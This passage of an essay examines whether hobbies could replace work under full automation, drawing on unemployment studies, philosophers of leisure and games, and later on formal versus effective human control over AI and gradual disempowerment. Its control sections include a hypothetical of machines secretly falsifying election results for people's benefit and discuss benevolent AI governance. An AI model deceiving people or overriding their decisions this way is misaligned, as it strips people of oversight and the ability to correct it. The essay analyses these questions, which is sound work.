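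It is harder to say how much of the harm comes from the norm of working. Retirement closed about a third of the gap in satisfaction between the unemployed and the employed. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* argues that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm, because retirement restored people's satisfaction to its level before they became unemployed. Both estimates can be right, since the unemployed in the survey were also poorer, less healthy and less educated than the people with jobs, and might have been less satisfied even if they had never been out of work.

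The gain was also much clearer for men. Among people with no earlier long spell of unemployment, retiring from unemployment raised men's satisfaction by 0.41 points more than retiring from a job, but the difference for women was close to zero. Hussam and colleagues also found that work in the refugee camps benefited mainly men. This pattern fits the explanation from norms if people expect men, more than women, to earn a living.

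Geographical comparisons support the same conclusion. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany that found a smaller gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people where unemployment was higher. Another study found a smaller gap in places with a weaker work ethic. The results on unemployment rates are a little ambiguous, since high unemployment can also narrow the gap by making people with jobs afraid of losing them.

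The other row of the table shows people who retired from jobs. They lost their timetable, their colleagues and about 3% of their household income (adjusted for household size), yet on average they were as satisfied as before. About 31% became more satisfied and about 31% became less satisfied. They had accepted retirement and didn't plan to go back to work, so they were perhaps the people it suited best. They could also look back on a career, which a 20-year-old in a fully automated economy couldn't do. Even so, it is hard to believe that a good life requires a job when so many people give one up with no apparent loss of satisfaction.

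### Structure, company and recognition

Between 2020 and 2024, another study in Marienthal examined what happens when unemployed people get jobs. Austria's employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). The work included childcare, carpentry, renovation, helping elderly people, looking after public gardens and beekeeping. Everyone who received an offer after the preparatory training accepted it, although refusal carried no penalty.

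Kasy and Lehner paired each of the first 62 participants with a similar person and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups while the second was still waiting. One set of questions measured Jahoda's latent functions and financial strain on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The waiting group averaged 0.57, and the group that had started averaged 0.68.

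| Part of the score | Waiting | Started | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Company | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Timetable | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Nearly a third of the total improvement came from less financial strain, which isn't surprising because the programme also raised monthly income from €888 to €1,280. Of the latent functions, recognition improved most and having a timetable improved least. Timetable was already the waiting group's best score, so most unemployed people in the town apparently hadn't lost all structure in their days.

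The differences in company, shared purpose and timetable are small enough to be due to chance. With only 21 or 22 people answering in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the Covid-19 pandemic may have limited people's company at work. Kasy and Lehner say the effects of employment itself could be about twice as large, since assignment to the early group raised employment by only about half. They found better overall well-being, but no clear change in anxiety or depression. When they later compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns, most of the benefits had lasted.

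The programme provided both work and money, so we can't tell which did more good. We also can't tell whether participants needed jobs or just something worthwhile to do. Many people garden, make furniture or keep bees for pleasure, but the participants in Gramatneusiedl received a wage for it, and the municipality wanted much of the work done. The wage and the demand for their work may be what gave them recognition.

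Hussam and colleagues found something similar in the refugee camps. When they looked for why work helped, they found little evidence that companionship or the work's value to the community explained it. Having the job also didn't change how people spent the rest of their day. The clearest difference was that workers felt more valuable to their families. This is only suggestive, because the experiment didn't vary these features separately. Still, in both studies the evidence is stronger for standing among other people than for a timetable or companionship.

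Jobs don't reliably provide Jahoda's latent functions. Susskind cites surveys in which almost 40% of British people thought their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world, and only half of American workers got a sense of identity from theirs. In a survey of 17 rich countries, a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning.

Work may affect people's moods even less than it affects how they judge their lives. Hetschko and colleagues describe an earlier study in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good over a whole day as employed people did. They felt sadder than employed people during the same activities, but they spent less of the day on unpleasant ones, especially work. They still judged their lives to be considerably worse. A hobby might fill their days pleasantly and leave them just as dissatisfied with their lives.

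School-leavers provide some of the most useful evidence about alternatives to a job. Paul and colleagues report that school-leavers' mental health improved if they found work or continued their education, and stagnated if they became unemployed. Education is unpaid, but it offers a timetable, company and a recognised place in society, so Jahoda may have been too pessimistic about unpaid substitutes. But most students expect education to lead to a job, and it might not have the same effect if there were no jobs to prepare for.

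### If nobody worked

No study has observed a whole society without work. Susskind argues that findings from societies organised around jobs may not hold in one where most adults don't have jobs. People now find meaning in work partly because they spend so much of their lives doing it, and they might find it elsewhere if they spent their time differently. Ideas about work have changed before. Plato would have denied citizenship to artisans, and Aristotle thought their way of life ignoble.

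Of the harms of losing work, shame seems the most likely to fade once the neighbours are jobless too. A man's family would also have no reason to think less of him for not earning. The retirement study suggests that losing this shame could make people noticeably more satisfied even if their days stayed the same.

It might take a long time, though. Most families in Marienthal had nobody in work, and nearly nine in ten of the refugees had not worked in the previous month, so few people in either place had many working neighbours to envy. Yet the villagers became apathetic, and the refugees benefited from having a job. Both groups were poor and had grown up where adults were expected to work. In the camps, a job may even have mattered more because so few people had one. Children who had never known a society where people had jobs might feel differently, but there is no evidence about them.

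The loss of company could also become less of a problem. An unemployed person today is free when most of her friends are at work, but in a fully automated society they would all be free at the same time. Work would no longer bring people together, though, so somebody would have to organise the choir or the football team. People who are good at organising would probably do well. Those who rely on a job to get them out of the house might not, and the advice to learn a hobby is least useful to them.

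The desire to be useful to other people may be the hardest to satisfy. A secure income would relieve a parent of the shame of failing to provide, but her family would also no longer depend on her earnings. She could still matter to them in other ways, as unpaid carers already do. The evidence doesn't show whether that would be enough for most people, or whether they would miss contributing something that strangers wanted.

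A 1938 review of more than 100 studies of unemployment, cited by Kasy and Lehner, concluded that losing work tended to make people apathetic rather than politically radical. The villagers in Marienthal had good reason to demand help from the government, but they dropped out of their political parties. Poverty may have caused their apathy, in which case a secure income would prevent it. But if the cause was the lack of work, people in an automated society could lose interest in politics while still having the right to vote.

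## Whether hobbies can replace work when nothing depends on them

Surveys can show whether people without work are satisfied with their lives, but someone could be satisfied with a life that lacked something important. Whether a life of hobbies would lack something important depends on what makes a life good, and people were debating that question before electronic computers existed.

### Keynes and Russell on leisure

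In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written at the start of the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off, and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over. He accepted that people might never have enough of the things that make them feel superior to others. But he thought they would soon meet their other needs and then give their energy to something besides making money.

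Keynes expected that life without work would bring a general "nervous breakdown". He thought this kind of breakdown was already common among the wives of well-to-do men in England and America, who no longer had to cook and clean but had found nothing more amusing to do. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to a heaven where she would do nothing while others sang. Only the singers would find such a life tolerable, he remarked, "and how few of us can sing!" Telling everyone to learn a hobby is telling them to acquire an ability that Keynes thought few people had.

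Keynes's essay is best known for its forecast of a fifteen-hour week, which he proposed as a remedy for idleness, not as an estimate of how much work the economy would require. He wrote that for many ages to come "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented", so people should share whatever work was left. He thought three hours a day would be enough for most of them. Keynes therefore supports a weaker claim than the hobby reply, namely that leisure would suit people who also had a small job.

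The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more cheerful. His *In Praise of Idleness* describes a hypothetical invention that lets pin makers produce twice as many pins in the same time, when the world already has all the pins it wants. In a sensible world everyone would work four hours instead of eight, but in the actual world half the men lose their jobs and the other half stay overworked. This creates as much leisure as the shorter day would, but the leisure makes people miserable.

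Russell wanted a four-hour day for everyone. He answered the objection that people wouldn't know how to fill the rest of the day by arguing that they chose passive amusements, such as the cinema, because work had tired them out. He conceded that using leisure well takes education, and that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly stops. He also credited the old leisure class with nearly everything we call civilisation, though he admitted that for every Darwin it produced tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought of anything cleverer than fox-hunting and punishing poachers. That ratio is less discouraging if leisure only has to make people happy, because the country gentlemen may have been happy.

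Like Keynes, Russell envisaged a society in which people still did some necessary work. He argued that everyone consumes what other people's labour has produced and so owes something in return. Under full automation, people could not repay that debt by working, but perhaps they would not owe one, since nobody would have laboured to feed them. The owners of the machines might still think people owed them something.

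In 1930 Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour work week within a hundred years, but people in rich countries still work far more than that. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames distribution, because working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky rejects two other explanations, that human wants have no limit and that work is the main source of meaning in life. He says the race to consume dates only from the late nineteenth century, and cites surveys in which people in most developed countries say they would prefer to work less. He thinks the public debate wrongly treats jobs and idleness as the only options, since full employment could include part-time work and people can be active in their leisure.

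Skidelsky argues well that people could bear a shorter working week, but going from forty hours to fifteen is different from going from fifteen to none. The last few hours may matter more than all the others, because someone who works fifteen hours can still think of herself as a nurse or a plumber, and other people still rely on her.

### The argument from contribution

The case against a life of hobbies can be set out in three premises.

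1. A good life needs achievement or contribution.
2. To contribute, your effort has to make a difference.
3. Under full automation, nobody's effort makes a difference.

If the argument is sound, nobody could live well under full automation, however absorbing their hobbies were. Four cases help test this claim: a chess player in a world where chess programs beat every human; a gardener whose local shop sells better vegetables than his for almost nothing; a scientist who has spent years on a question that a machine has now answered; and a parent whose child a machine could look after more skilfully.

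Some economists hold a strong form of the claim that a good life needs contribution. Susskind quotes Daron Acemoglu, who has written that a society needs good jobs to make a meaningful, fulfilling life possible. The many people who are content in retirement count against that view. Susskind also quotes Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that a man quickly degenerates without "some hard work to do, some difficulties to overcome". Marshall may well be right, but a difficulty, such as a strong opponent at the chess club, doesn't have to be useful to anyone.

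The argument starts from the premise that a good life requires achievement *or* contribution, but it shows only that full automation makes contribution impossible. To support its conclusion, it would also have to show that achievement isn't enough for a good life or that full automation rules out achievement too.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, think automation threatens achievement. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person's own actions produced it, how much effort it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Workers who build a car to a machine's design can claim less credit than workers who design the car themselves. But a chess player who beats another person has made her own moves, with considerable effort and because she wanted to, and a gardener has grown his own beans. These results do the world little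 good, but Danaher and Nyholm accept that a result of no particular value can still be an achievement.

Their paper opens with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that he was not at the top even if he became the number one. His despair is evidence that machines can spoil an activity for someone without taking away his income or his opponents. But he had lost the chance to be the best player there is, which hardly anyone has at anything. A club player has always known that thousands of people could beat her, so a program that beats all of them too makes little difference to her enjoyment of the game.

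People can make a difference even when the result would have happened without them. A surgeon has saved her patient's life even if a colleague would have operated just as well had she been ill. If work made a difference only when nobody else would have done it, a great many people with jobs today would contribute nothing.

A defender of the argument can reply that the surgeon's case is special because surgeons are scarce. While she operates on one patient, her colleague can operate on another, so her work lets them save more people between them. If a machine surgeon stood idle in the next room and cost nothing to run, her operation would save nobody extra. And if she was less skilled than the machine, the patient would be foolish to choose her. This is a good reply, and it identifies something that full automation would change. Today any one worker can be replaced, but the work would not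 get done if everyone stopped.

The claim that nobody's effort would make any difference is still too strong. As long as computing power is scarce, the cook in the earlier example saves a machine some time, even if an hour of her work is worth only 4 cents. But that difference is probably too small to build a life around.

The claim is false where the result depends on who produces it. A child who wants her father to come to the school play will not be content with a machine in his seat, even a more attentive one. The Philosophers' Magazine describes work as meaningful when it serves, in a way specific to what you do, a larger goal that you care about and have helped to set. The parent meets that test more fully than most people with jobs. The scientist meets it least well of the four, because she wanted to find something out and it has already been found.

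### Suits on games

If achievement can be worth having without being useful, games are the clearest examples. Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." Suits was disagreeing with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances.

Thomas Hurka explains the definition in his part of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. A game has a goal that you could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest way of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing, since he would rather have the machine.

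On this definition, full automation could turn the gardener into a player without changing anything he does. He digs the same bed and plants the same beans, but he no longer needs to and does it because he likes growing them.

Suits went further and claimed that in utopia everyone would mainly play games. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his reasoning. He saw work as giving up something good, such as leisure, for something better, such as survival. He thought a sensible person tries to make such sacrifices unnecessary, so the aim of work is to end the need for it. One character in his utopia could get a house by ordering it telepathically, but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill.

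Hurka thinks good games are worth playing for their own sake because they are difficult, though he doesn't accept that games are the highest good. He values a complicated achievement by counting one unit for each goal you reach, plus one more for every other goal you reached as a means to it. Suppose the gardener wants to serve a lunch he has grown himself. He needs potatoes and tomatoes, and each crop requires two smaller tasks, such as raising seedlings and keeping off blight. The four tasks are worth one unit each, the two crops three each, and the lunch seven, which makes 17. Seven unconnected successes would be worth only 7. Hurka says the numbers are artificial, but he uses them to show that none of this value depends on whether a shop sells potatoes.

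He also sees value in loving difficulty for its own sake, as amateurs do and purely professional players don't. *Games and the Good Life* counts play itself as a value alongside achievement. That seems right, because the gardener may spend a good afternoon on something easy.

But Hurka thinks people in Suits's utopia would miss out on achievements that meet a real need. Freeing a nation from oppression does more good than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, and he argues that it is also the better thing to have done with one's life. People in utopia could farm or practise medicine as a game, but nobody would go without food or treatment if they stopped. Hurka considers this a real loss but still thinks utopia could be better overall. That must be right, because nobody would keep a disease going so that doctors could have the satisfaction of treating it.

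The scientist loses the same good, because she will never be the person who told the world the answer. She can still achieve something by working it out without looking at the machine's answer, as people do with crosswords. She can also read the machine's answer and try to understand it. Hurka values knowledge most when general principles explain many particular facts, and a reader can have that kind of knowledge as fully as a discoverer can. She may therefore be better off than before if she went into science to understand the world, but if she wanted to add to what people know, she has lost her purpose, and treating her old question as a puzzle will not restore it.

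Suits's account of games fits the parent worst. A golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole harms nobody, but a father would be doing something wrong if he refused a machine's better treatment for his daughter's fever to keep looking after her challenging. You can't treat an activity as a game when someone else would suffer from the inefficient method, so the parent's reasons have to come from what the child needs.

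### Danaher's retreat into games

John Danaher, the first author of the paper about Lee Sedol, gives the fullest defence of a life without work in his book *Automation and Utopia*. His own summary, *Automation and Utopia is now available*, begins from the claim that work is bad for most people most of the time. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) describes this as a collective problem, not a claim that everybody hates their job. Taking a job makes sense for each person, but when everyone does so, the resulting system leaves many workers insecure, subjects them to their employers' arbitrary power and takes over their free time.

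He also sees that automation would extend beyond the jobs people dislike. Machines that could replace most workers could probably also make scientific discoveries and relieve suffering, which are among the most satisfying things people do. Even if people still took part, machines might make these activities so easy that human effort made little difference to the result. Automation could therefore take away much of what people hoped to do once they were free from work.

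Danaher considers two responses. The first is for people to enhance themselves with technology to keep up with the machines, but he doubts that this would work in time, and if it did, it might only draw them back into work. He prefers the second, in which people leave useful activity to the machines and retreat into "virtual" worlds. By this he means a life made up largely of games, with plenty of time for family and friends. He adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose, but what happens inside the game can still matter because players develop real skills and make real friends.

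One of his arguments is that people flourish when they try to do something well for its own sake, that economic pressure distorts this attitude, and that a life of games would remove the pressure. He has a point, since deadlines can make people rush their work. But customers also hold a craftsman to a standard, because a cobbler's shoes have to fit. A hobby needs some other test that the hobbyist can't explain away, such as the opponent in chess or the weather in gardening. Someone who writes poems and never shows them to anyone may never find out whether they are any good.

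### Bostrom on jobs and the usefulness of effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take only people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which technology could also make their unpaid effort unnecessary. In shallow redundancy, people still have reason to exercise because it keeps them healthy, study because they can't learn otherwise, and look after children because children need it. In deep redundancy, a drug would do as much good as a run, a device could put knowledge directly into the brain, and a machine would bring up children better than their parents could.

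Full automation concerns economically useful tasks, so it does not by itself go as far as deep redundancy. Most hobbies would still be useful to the people who have them, which makes "learn a hobby" easier to defend under full automation than in the case Bostrom addresses.

| | Usefulness that remains when only jobs go | What survives even if effort is no longer useful |
|---|---|---|
| Chess player | Keeping her mind active | Skill, a real contest, rank among human players |
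| Gardener | Exercise and fresh food | Skill, pleasure, attachment to his own plot |
| Scientist | Learning by study | Understanding, the pleasure of solving a puzzle |
| Parent | Daily care, if no machine provides it | Love, shared history, the child's wish for this parent |

Bostrom thinks much of value would survive even in the deeper case. Pleasure and rich experience need no further purpose, and some activities are worth doing for themselves. People can also adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they decide to care about winning a game. Culture and relationships would give them other purposes, such as carrying on a tradition, keeping a promise or doing something for a friend who wants them in particular to do it.

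A drawback of artificial purposes is that you can drop them whenever they become hard. The scientist who treats her question as a puzzle can look up the answer on any bad afternoon, and the only consequence is that the puzzle ends. People with strong self-discipline might not mind this. Others could make themselves accountable by joining a team that can't play without them. Unlike a solitary hobby, a shared one can therefore provide accountability as well as company.

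Purposes that come from relationships look the most secure because nobody has to invent them, but even these depend partly on what people do. Children become attached to those who bring them up. A parent who left nearly all the care to a better-qualified machine might find after a few years that his daughter ran to the machine when she was hurt. He can still let the machine treat her fevers, but to remain the person she wants, he has to do some things himself that it could do better.

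### A reason for others to bargain

The most favorable accounts of life after work are fairly convincing for the chess player, the gardener and the parent. The scientist has a stronger complaint, but she could still live well. But none of these accounts shows how a hobby would give outsiders a reason to bargain with you. If the obstacles are unnecessary and winning serves no larger purpose, outsiders lose nothing when you stop. The chess club would miss its best player, and a child would miss her father far more, but neither of them controls the food supply. If the gardener's income stopped, he could eat his own vegetables for a while, but he would have no leverage over whoever had stopped it. A hobby that produced something powerful people wanted and couldn't get elsewhere would already be close to a job.

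Danaher assumes that everyone would receive a fair share of what the machines produce, and he calls the loss of income easy to solve in theory, though perhaps difficult in practice. The people in his game-like world would also leave the reduction of inequality largely to the machines. Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of his book, lists human agency among the things he expects a virtual utopia to secure. But the agency a chess player has over her next move gives her no say in how large her share of the machines' output will be next year.

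## What it means for humans to be in control

People who answer mass job loss with "learn a hobby" assume that people will keep enough authority to maintain the payments they live on and to repair the arrangement if it goes wrong. They usually say that humans will stay in charge, which could mean that the law still gives people the last word or that people can still change what happens. The law could give people the last word even in a society where they could no longer change anything.

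### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to decide, which people get from a vote, an office or a property title. Effective control is the ability to change what happens, including by reversing a decision already made. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes nearly the same distinction. It describes a boss who may overrule her subordinate on anything. If he knows far more about the options than she does, and wants roughly what she wants, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, so in practice he makes the decisions. The paper describes the same pattern in companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, senior managers may dominate the board, and those managers often rubber-stamp what their own divisions propose.

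The boss lacks only information, but other people know what is going on and can't do anything about it, so a definition of control has to cover more than knowledge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, as long as the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Everyone wants the sun to rise and it always does, but nobody controls it. Likewise, people don't control a basic income just because it arrives every month whatever they do. They control it only if they could raise it, or restore it after a cut.

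People have effective control over something to the extent that it passes four tests:

- They can find out what is happening.
- They can form a preference of their own about it.
- Somebody or something acts on that preference.
- They can reverse the result later.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can have meaningful influence over AI without supervising each action or understanding every component, provided that their institutions let them shape its objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. On this view, a society does not lose control of its power grid merely by letting machines run it.

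The requirement that the preference be their own is harder to check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of a user who is unconsciously pressured into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. If a machine supplied people's preferences and then satisfied them, people would get what they wanted without having decided for themselves what to want.

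### Which humans

Suppose one man owns all the machines and they obey only him. He passes all four tests and everyone else may fail them, yet humans are still in control. The phrase "humans in control" blurs the differences between three outcomes: most people share control, a few people hold it, or no person does.

Even careful definitions of human control can leave out who holds it. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but accept that this leaves open how influence is distributed. A dictatorship and a democracy could have the same score. Chin and colleagues recommend always asking who is in control, and at what level.

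People can lose control without a machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues point out that this can happen when AI disrupts the systems people rely on. Thousands of automated firms might each follow their owner's instructions while nobody, human or machine, could change the economy's overall direction.

Someone with a basic income and a hobby might live the same way from day to day whether a few people held control or nobody did. In both cases the money arrives and she has no say in how much. But she might be able to persuade or shame a ruling group, and its members will eventually die. They might also be cruel to her for reasons a machine wouldn't have. If nobody has control, even a mistake that everyone recognises may go uncorrected.

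Protection against one of these outcomes may not help with the other. Spreading the ownership of machines widely makes it harder for a few people to take control, but it achieves little if all the owners leave their decisions to the same software. Making machines perfectly obedient keeps humans in control, but it would also help a dictator.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe people as disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

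Their figures for consumer spending help illustrate relative disempowerment. American consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so households decide how roughly $70 of every $100 is spent. If the economy grew a hundredfold while household spending tripled, households would decide how to spend $210 of every $10,000, or about 2%. People would be three times as rich, but most of the economy would be devoted to things they hadn't asked for. In the extreme version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nearly all activity might go into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no human understands or needs.

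People could account for only 2% of spending and still be in control, because a legislature that answered to them could tax or restrict the other 98%. But their control would depend much more on politics than on what they buy.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to culture. They compare the possible future of human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples can use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

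Absolute disempowerment could come about if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if firms stopped maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Anything that needs only cheap computing, such as expert chess lessons, might stay plentiful even if people lacked land and basic goods.

Kulveit and colleagues also compare people in a state of absolute disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, which others feed and house by means the cattle neither understand nor influence. The cattle have enough to eat, but they can't secure their own food. They eat because it suits the farmer, and he can change his mind. If that dependence is enough for absolute disempowerment, a person could be absolutely disempowered and still live comfortably for years.

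### A monarch, a shareholder and an heir

A constitutional monarch has impressive formal powers, but ministers make the decisions. In *The English Constitution*, the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot gave the monarch three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He thought a wise king would want no others, because a well-informed king's objections would at least trouble the minister who had to answer them. Queen Victoria expected more. In a memorandum about Lord Palmerston, her foreign secretary, she required him to tell her exactly what he proposed, send her foreign despatches in good time, and not change a measure once she had approved it. If he failed to do so, she might dismiss him.

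A hard-working monarch can therefore find out what is happening and form a view. She has to persuade ministers to get her way, and to reverse something she can do little more than dissolve Parliament and hope the voters agree with her.

Bagehot doubted that many monarchs would work hard. A despot who neglects his duties may cause a revolution, but a constitutional king keeps his place and income whatever he does, so "why should he work?" Bagehot added that ministers who gain power from the king's inattention won't be too eager to correct it. Someone with a vote, a basic income and an absorbing hobby would be in a similar position, and might keep all her rights but gradually stop using them. But her income would be less safe than the king's if it depended on the politics she was neglecting.

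People who own shares through an index fund, which buys every company on a list, have even less influence, because the fund usually votes on their behalf. In December 2026, America's securities regulator said that firms running such funds could stop voting, abstain or pass the decision on (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). The fund manager Vanguard already lets investors choose among several ready-made voting policies. It counted 22 million eligible investors in February (Vanguard, 2026) and reported in September that more than half a million had taken part (Vanguard, 2026). That is roughly one in forty, if the number eligible hadn't changed much.

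Even an investor who picks a voting policy affects only a tiny fraction of the votes, and she can't undo a merger she dislikes. She can sell her holding, but the companies will carry on as before. Selling works well when there is somewhere better to put the money, but it would help her less if she objected to how the whole economy was run.

A person whom benevolent machines look after is like an heir whose trustees manage his estate. The trustees must act in his interest, though he may never have chosen them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers whether a superintelligent AI could govern on similar terms. Under the theory he discusses, people need not choose their governor, but the governor must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable.

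The heir can't direct the investments, but he can usually demand accounts and ask a court to remove a trustee who robs him. That control is limited, but perhaps enough for a good life. It depends on a court that the trustees don't run and whose judges can follow the accounts. Rost argues that if the governor were far more capable than the people it governed, checks that now work independently would weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to oversee it.

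### The limits of control today

Suppose 60% of voters want a company to switch off a data centre. In a liberal democracy, they can't count on getting their way. The company has property rights, judges may strike down a law aimed at a single firm, and the next election may be three years away. Voters themselves want some of these obstacles, since anyone might need protection from a majority one day. A large majority that cared enough for long enough could probably get a law passed and later repealed.

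Control is therefore already limited and indirect, but it exists. The voters' route in the data centre example is slow and uncertain, yet people have used similar ones to close nuclear power stations. The example therefore doesn't support the argument, mentioned by Chin and colleagues, that humans never had control and so can't lose it. No democracy has ever given a majority whatever it wants at once, so failing to meet that standard under full automation wouldn't show that people had lost control.

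A fairer test compares what voters can do now with what they could do once work is automated. If voters now need five years and a 60% majority to switch off the data centre, and later need ten years and 80%, they will have lost some control. If no majority could switch it off, they will have lost control entirely, even if they still vote in the same way.

The comparison also helps us avoid blaming automation for old problems. Companies sometimes ignored the law, and rich people bought political influence, long before AI could do anyone's job. Whether AI makes these problems worse depends on how people might lose the control they have, either because nobody needs their work or because they delegate too much.

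### Whether control matters if people are well kept

Some people would gladly give up control if machines could govern better than people do and provide everyone with comfort and time for hobbies. They may be more afraid of powerful machines that take orders from humans, since those humans could be tyrants or a vengeful majority. Chin and colleagues summarise a related argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not.

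This view has some force, because people have often used power over one another very badly. One reply is that control protects people's welfare if circumstances change. Bagehot recounts that when Madame de Staël praised benevolent despotism to Emperor Alexander of Russia, he replied that it was "only a happy accident". Bagehot agreed that no royal family keeps producing able and well-meaning rulers. Machines needn't have that problem, since an exact copy is as benevolent as the original, but their owners may change, an update may alter their behaviour, or instructions that used to serve people well may stop doing so.

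Aghion and Tirole's model gives an idea of how much this protection is worth. Suppose an owner investigates a fraction E of decisions and makes the best choice for herself in each, while her manager makes the rest. If his choices are worth a fraction a of what hers would be, she gets E + (1 − E)a of the best possible result. (This leaves out what it costs her to investigate, and assumes that he always knows the options.)

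| | His choices are worth 80% of hers | His choices are worth 30% of hers |
|---|---|---|
| She investigates nine decisions in ten | 98% | 93% |
| She investigates one decision in ten | 82% | 37% |

The inattentive owner does nearly as well as the attentive one while the manager shares most of her aims, and she has much more time for hobbies. If the manager's aims drift, she loses more than half of what she was getting. So people will be most tempted to give up control when they are getting on well without it.

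Control can also harm people's welfare, because people who can reverse bad decisions can also reverse good ones. They can usually correct such a mistake later, whereas they may be unable to regain control once they have given it up. But some mistakes, such as starting a nuclear war, leave nobody to correct them, and a defender of machine government could reasonably say he is worried about those.

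The other reply is that self-government has value of its own, even if the machines would always treat people well. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if he never uses it, so a slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and argues that freedom requires more than living without interference. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who couldn't effectively contest its decisions. He also cites David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them.

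Robert Dahl objected to rule by wise guardians partly because no group of people has shown the knowledge and virtue it requires. Rost observes that a superintelligent machine might appear to have the knowledge, which would leave open whether there is anything wrong with guardianship itself. Kulveit and colleagues evidently think there is. They regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they had chosen.

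It is hard to say how much this loss would matter to any one person. Most people already have one vote among millions and live under laws they had no real part in making. But if machines secretly falsified election results whenever voters were about to choose badly, and always made people's lives better by doing so, many voters who found out would feel wronged. They would have trouble naming any harm they had suffered, but they presumably want to decide for themselves as well as live under good decisions. Others would be content with the results, and they would not obviously be mistaken.

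People who care only about comfort still have reason to want some control. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is perhaps the most favourable to them. It holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already had reason to do, even if they don't understand its reasoning. But as Rost notes, Raz limits this to cases where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves. Without that ability, they couldn't tell whether the machines were still serving them well, and knowing would help only if they could also replace the machines.

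## The argument that people keep power only while they are needed

People need some leverage over those who run their society to replace them, or even to get a payment restored. According to one pessimistic argument, most people have this leverage only because those in charge need them, and automation will take it away. The argument has three premises.

1. Rulers and owners treat ordinary people well partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
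2. Full automation removes that need.
3. Nothing else of equal strength replaces it.

If all of these claims are true, rulers and owners will treat people worse under full automation than they do now. How much worse depends on how much of their current treatment of people comes from needing them. If governments provide a tenth of their services because they need healthy workers and soldiers, people might hardly notice the change, but if the share is nine-tenths, people could lose almost all of those services.

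The claim that automation removes the need for people is the easiest to accept. Comparative advantage might still give the cook a job at 4 cents an hour, but a strike by cooks at that wage would cost a government almost nothing, and so would losing the tax on their wages.

People get leverage from being needed only if they can withhold what others need and others can't easily take it by force. Slaveholders needed their slaves' work but could force them to do it, so being needed didn't protect the slaves from brutal treatment.

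### Bargains with rulers

The sociologist Charles Tilly described bargains of this kind in his history of how European states formed. Rulers wanted to fight wars, and they needed men and money from their subjects to do it. Taking these by force provoked revolts, so rulers often bargained for them, and their subjects gained courts, assemblies and rights in return. On this account, a king who could have fought with machines and paid for them from his own mines would have had much less reason to call a parliament.

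In the nineteenth century, elites in Britain and several other European countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax the elites. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

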